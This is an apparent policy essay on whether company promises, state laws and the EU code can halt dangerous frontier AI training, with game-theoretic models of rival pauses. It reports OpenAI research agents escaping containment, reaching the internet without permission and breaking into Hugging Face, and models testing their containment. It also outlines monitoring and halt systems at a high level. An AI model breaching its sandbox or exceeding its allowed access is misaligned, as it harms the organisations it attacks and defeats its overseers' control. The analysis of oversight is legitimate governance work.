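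The two-week pause is weaker evidence of compliance than it appears. OpenAI described it in the past tense on 18 August. If it was over by then, it must have begun by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August. OpenAI later said that the pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and was meant to harden its training systems. So the clause can explain the restrictions on Astra from 7 August, but probably not the start of the pause.

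The wording probably allows the generous reading, mainly because of the word "specified", but outsiders can't check it. In version 2, OpenAI referred to a High standard and gave examples in an appendix, but it set out no equivalent for Critical. In its August list, OpenAI also didn't say which controls made up the Critical standard or when it considered that standard complete.

OpenAI also did not update the framework before it had a Critical model, although it had expected to. Version 2 had left the hardest rules for later, and on 18 August OpenAI was still promising a revision.

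### A second pause, and safety cases for training

In August, OpenAI isolated its training systems from the internet more strictly and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. If the monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

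A research model still gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In November, OpenAI reported that frontier training ran without live internet access, that its strongest models were continually testing the containment, and that a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This second pause was broader than the first, and it followed a model's actions. It is close to the rule that the evidence from May and July supports, under which a breakout stops the run until the company has fixed the cause.

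On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a Chinese-language report, describes the procedure. Before starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run, the team documents its alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. A newly discovered flaw that undermines the safety case triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

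This is a better design than the Critical clause. It covers ordinary frontier runs as well as the most extreme models, and one worried executive can stop a run without persuading the others. The automatic pause also addresses the failure in May, when people noticed warning signs but didn't act on them. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

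### Can one company's promise be believed?

Suppose companies A and B are building similar models. A is one month ahead and needs three months to make its training safe. If A pauses alone, B reaches the dangerous capability one month after A would have, with whatever safeguards B has. The pause delays the danger by one month, and A loses its lead. If A were four months ahead, the same pause would delay the danger by the full three months, and A would still be ahead. A lone pause therefore delays the danger by the length of the pause or the length of the lead, whichever is shorter. This is the logic behind Anthropic's promise to delay only while it has a significant lead.

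Whether A will pause also depends on what it expects of B. In the table, A's payoff comes first, and the numbers are invented.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A continues** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies do best if both pause. Pausing is worth 4 to A if B also pauses and 0 if B continues, while continuing is worth 3 if B pauses and 2 if B continues. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* on average and continuing is worth *p* + 2, so pausing is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. Two companies that want to pause may therefore both continue if each thinks the other is only 50% likely to pause. If continuing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, say because the winner took the whole market, A would do better to continue whatever it believed about B, so more trust wouldn't help.

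Competitor clauses make sense in the first case. A company can honestly offer to pause if a rival does, provided each can see what the other is doing. But such a clause is also dangerous, because it lets a company justify lowering its safeguards by pointing to a rival that has lowered its own.

OpenAI tries to limit this in its version. If it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own safeguards. It must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to prove it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one.

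The first condition would do the most to prevent harm, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has been met. The third keeps OpenAI's standard above its rival's, but the gap can be small, so the least careful company can still lower the standard. OpenAI didn't invoke the clause in its August and September announcements about Astra. But rivals also affect its ordinary decisions, because its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the three conditions don't apply to that judgment.

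Anthropic's latest delay shows how little one company's pause may achieve. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. It is plausible that the effect would be much shorter than the pause, since rivals are still training and Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research.

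That estimate measures only the delay, but a pause can also be worthwhile for the work done during it. OpenAI's engineers rebuilt parts of its training systems while runs were on hold, which is harder to do while those systems are busy. The September escape shows that the first round of repairs was incomplete, though it may still have helped. If six weeks of better security protects every later model Anthropic trains, the benefit could be far larger than a three-day delay suggests.

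A pause may also make the next one easier. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Three months later Anthropic delayed a training run, although its policy doesn't appear to have required it. OpenAI's example may not have influenced that decision, but both companies have now shown that they can stop some frontier training for weeks and stay in business. That should make each a little more willing to believe the other.

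Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has shown that it would keep training paused for many months while a rival overtook it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among companies, backed by governments, so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a later company post, reports OpenAI's argument that a company holding back alone can fall behind. Anthropic gave much the same reason for withdrawing its promise. Because both companies have said in advance that they may not be able to sustain a long pause alone, it would be unwise to rely on either to make one.

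## Which laws and proposed agreements reach training?

Unlike a company's own promise, a law can bind every AI company in a country. Legislators have used that power cautiously. In 2024 California came close to regulating training directly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047. The laws that followed mostly require companies to write and follow their own safety rules.

### SB 1047

The first version of SB 1047 required a developer to decide, before training, whether it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities in the finished model, which the bill called a "positive safety determination". By April 2024, the drafters had made this step optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption" (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). A developer that couldn't rule out the danger needed safeguards before training,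 and could not start training at all if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained.

That would have required developers to justify a training run in advance, but it depended on forecasting a model's capabilities, which developers do badly. Amendments in the California Assembly removed the exemption, so every covered developer would have had to implement the safeguards. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), also lacks the outright ban on starting a risky run.

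| When | What the final text required of the developer |
|---|---|
| Before training | Protect the model against sophisticated attackers; be able to shut down training and every copy under its control; adopt a safety protocol with tests and conditions for a shutdown, and publish a redacted copy |
| Before any use beyond training or evaluating the model | Test for critical harm and add safeguards; do not use or release the model if an unreasonable risk remains |
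| Every year | Review the protocol; from 2026, hire an outside auditor |
| Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident | Report it to the state's Attorney General |

Critical harm meant, for example, mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The ban on risky use covered internal deployment as well as release. A company could have trained a model with any level of dangerous capability, but it could not then have used that model to help develop a successor if doing so created an unreasonable risk.

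This ban would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because OpenAI was evaluating them at the time. The bill's duties before training might have done more, if the model was large enough to be covered. OpenAI would have needed a working shutdown and written conditions for using it. It might also have had to report the agent that reached the internet in May, if that escape had measurably raised the risk of critical harm.

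The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. If a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. If that compute cost $1 billion, the maximum penalties would be $100 million and $300 million.

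Supporters, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, saw these as modest duties for companies that had already promised to test their models. After winning amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that such rules belonged to the federal government. Other opponents worried about the effect on open models, whose makers can't recall downloaded copies. The final text partly addressed this concern, since the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, and anyone who spent enough on fine-tuning a model became the developer of the result.

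Newsom argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The law firm Foley (2024) also singles out the choice of covered models as Newsom's concern. He had a point, because a state agency could have changed the computing limit from 2027 but not the $100 million floor, so a cheap and dangerous model would have stayed outside the law. His other complaint, that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, is weaker here, because theft and loss of control can happen before a model has any customers.

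### What the states passed instead

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Each developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights and the risk of catastrophe from internal use, including from a model that evades oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.1% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run.

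SB 53 affects training mainly by making a company's own promises enforceable. It doesn't require a company to get permission for a training run or to reach any particular level of safety first. If Anthropic had kept its pause clause and then ignored it, California could have sued. This gives companies an incentive to promise less, since doing so reduces their legal risk. Anthropic withdrew the clause eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, though it gave other reasons.

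New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 add stronger checks but do not require a licence to train. Under the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, large developers must publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's law takes effect at about the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor could find that a company had broken its own rules on training, but would have little to report if those rules were weak.

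### The EU code

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at a tenth of California's. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing a systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or of learning that it will, and it may learn this before training starts.

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, and its safety and security chapter sets out one way to meet the Act's duties for these models. Signatories agree to:

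- give their safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- run lighter tests at set points during development, which they can define by the amount of training compute
- protect unreleased weights against specified kinds of attacker, including insiders
- go ahead with development, release or use only if they find the systemic risks acceptable.

The condition on going ahead is the closest thing to a legal limit on training now in force in the West, but each provider sets and applies its own criteria for what is acceptable. The AI Office is also notified early but gets most of its evidence late, because the full report on a model is due only when the provider puts it on the European market. A model that a company uses only for its own internal processes falls largely outside the Act.

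OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can use its powers under the Act to demand information from these providers, test their models, order models off the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in sales, 3% is $600 million, far more than California can impose.

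### How OpenAI reads its duties

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both SB 53 and the EU code. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released, and to internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. SB 53 is broader because it lists evading oversight as just one example of the risks from internal use.

OpenAI also reads the code's duties during development narrowly. It says that risk assessment "may" take place throughout a model's life. It gives the release of an updated model and a suspected change in a model's risks as examples of when to run a lighter test, but it lists no point in a training run. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI says it will not deploy the model until it has reduced the risk. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve further development, which suggests that it could also withhold approval, but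 it never says that it would stop training.

OpenAI designates the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53, but its promise to halt development of a Critical model is in the Preparedness Framework, which it uses for practices beyond its legal duties. California would therefore probably find the promise harder to enforce than if it were in the framework the law requires.

The security section of the framework that OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May lists encrypted weights, access that requires approval from several people, and isolated environments with restricted outside connections "by default". Two days before publication, one of OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission. The section may have described the company's policy accurately, but a regulator who had only the document would not have known about the escape.

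### Proposals to slow every company at once

All of these laws leave the decision to start training with the company, so a careful developer can still lose ground to a careless one. To address this problem, employees of the leading companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They did not ask for a slowdown itself, and the letter sets no duties or penalties.

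OpenAI went a little further in September. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules and shared "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. Lehane wrote that safety should come first if companies can't meet a bar without slowing the growth of capabilities. This is a considerable change for a company that opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, but Lehane didn't say where the bars should be or who should decide that a company had missed one. Lehane also made a more concrete request, that companies promptly notify any organisation whose systems a model breaks into during development or evaluation.

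Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) offered the most detailed plan. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. This would revive the idea behind SB 1047's early text, except that someone other than the developer could make the final decision.

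Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could extend the period. The rule targets automated AI research, and the company could still sell the model or train other models with older tools.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated for the AI Futures Project that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. They are very uncertain, but they far exceed the two to three days of delay that the same group expects from Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining.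 A company could weaken the rule by dividing a large advance into steps too small to count as "significantly" more capable.

The companies have signed a much weaker agreement. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. They agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules, according to Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The six companies have since agreed to form safety teams and hire outside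 auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

### Regulatory capture and liability

AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), citing Axios, reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that a leading company is shaping the rules to suit itself and burden its rivals. Licensed testers and government approval could have that effect, since large companies can pay for lawyers and withstand delays. The waiting period fits the charge less well, because the company with the best model to use would lose the most from waiting.

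Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Courts would make companies pay for the harm they caused, and no official would have to guess which training runs were dangerous. But product liability does little about a model that nobody has sold, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes a passage in which Amodei says he wants both regulation and liability, and agrees with him.

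Lifland thinks domestic rules won't be enough without an international agreement, because making superintelligent AI safe may take many years of slower development and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate with China during the pause. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

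Congress may not adopt even the domestic part. Democrats take control of both houses in January and their leaders favour legislation, but the White House may be unreceptive, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). A federal law could also remove some existing duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

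### Checking what happens inside a company

Regulators can't see a training run from outside the way they can see a release. Power use or chip purchases might show them that a company is doing a great deal of computing, but not whether it is training a new model or serving customers. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who could train a covered model, and to keep the ability to shut them down. This would help find an unknown developer who rents computers, but it would reveal little about how a known company's model behaves.

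A waiting period is even harder to check. The inspector needs to know which model wrote a piece of training code or suggested an experiment, so the company must keep complete logs and let someone independent read them. This is the best argument for Amodei's embedded evaluators. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's comparison with bank supervision fails because bank regulators are effective only when serious government penalties back them up.

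The fine needed to make a company pause training depends on how often inspectors catch violations. In the earlier invented example of two rival companies, continuing alone is worth 5 to a company, pausing together 4, continuing together 2 and pausing alone 0. An expected penalty of more than 2 would make pausing the better choice whatever the rival did. A fine slightly above 2 is enough if inspectors catch every violation, but it has to exceed 8 if they catch only one in four. With poor inspection, legislators would need penalties so large that a court might hesitate to impose them, and even those would not bind a rival in another country.
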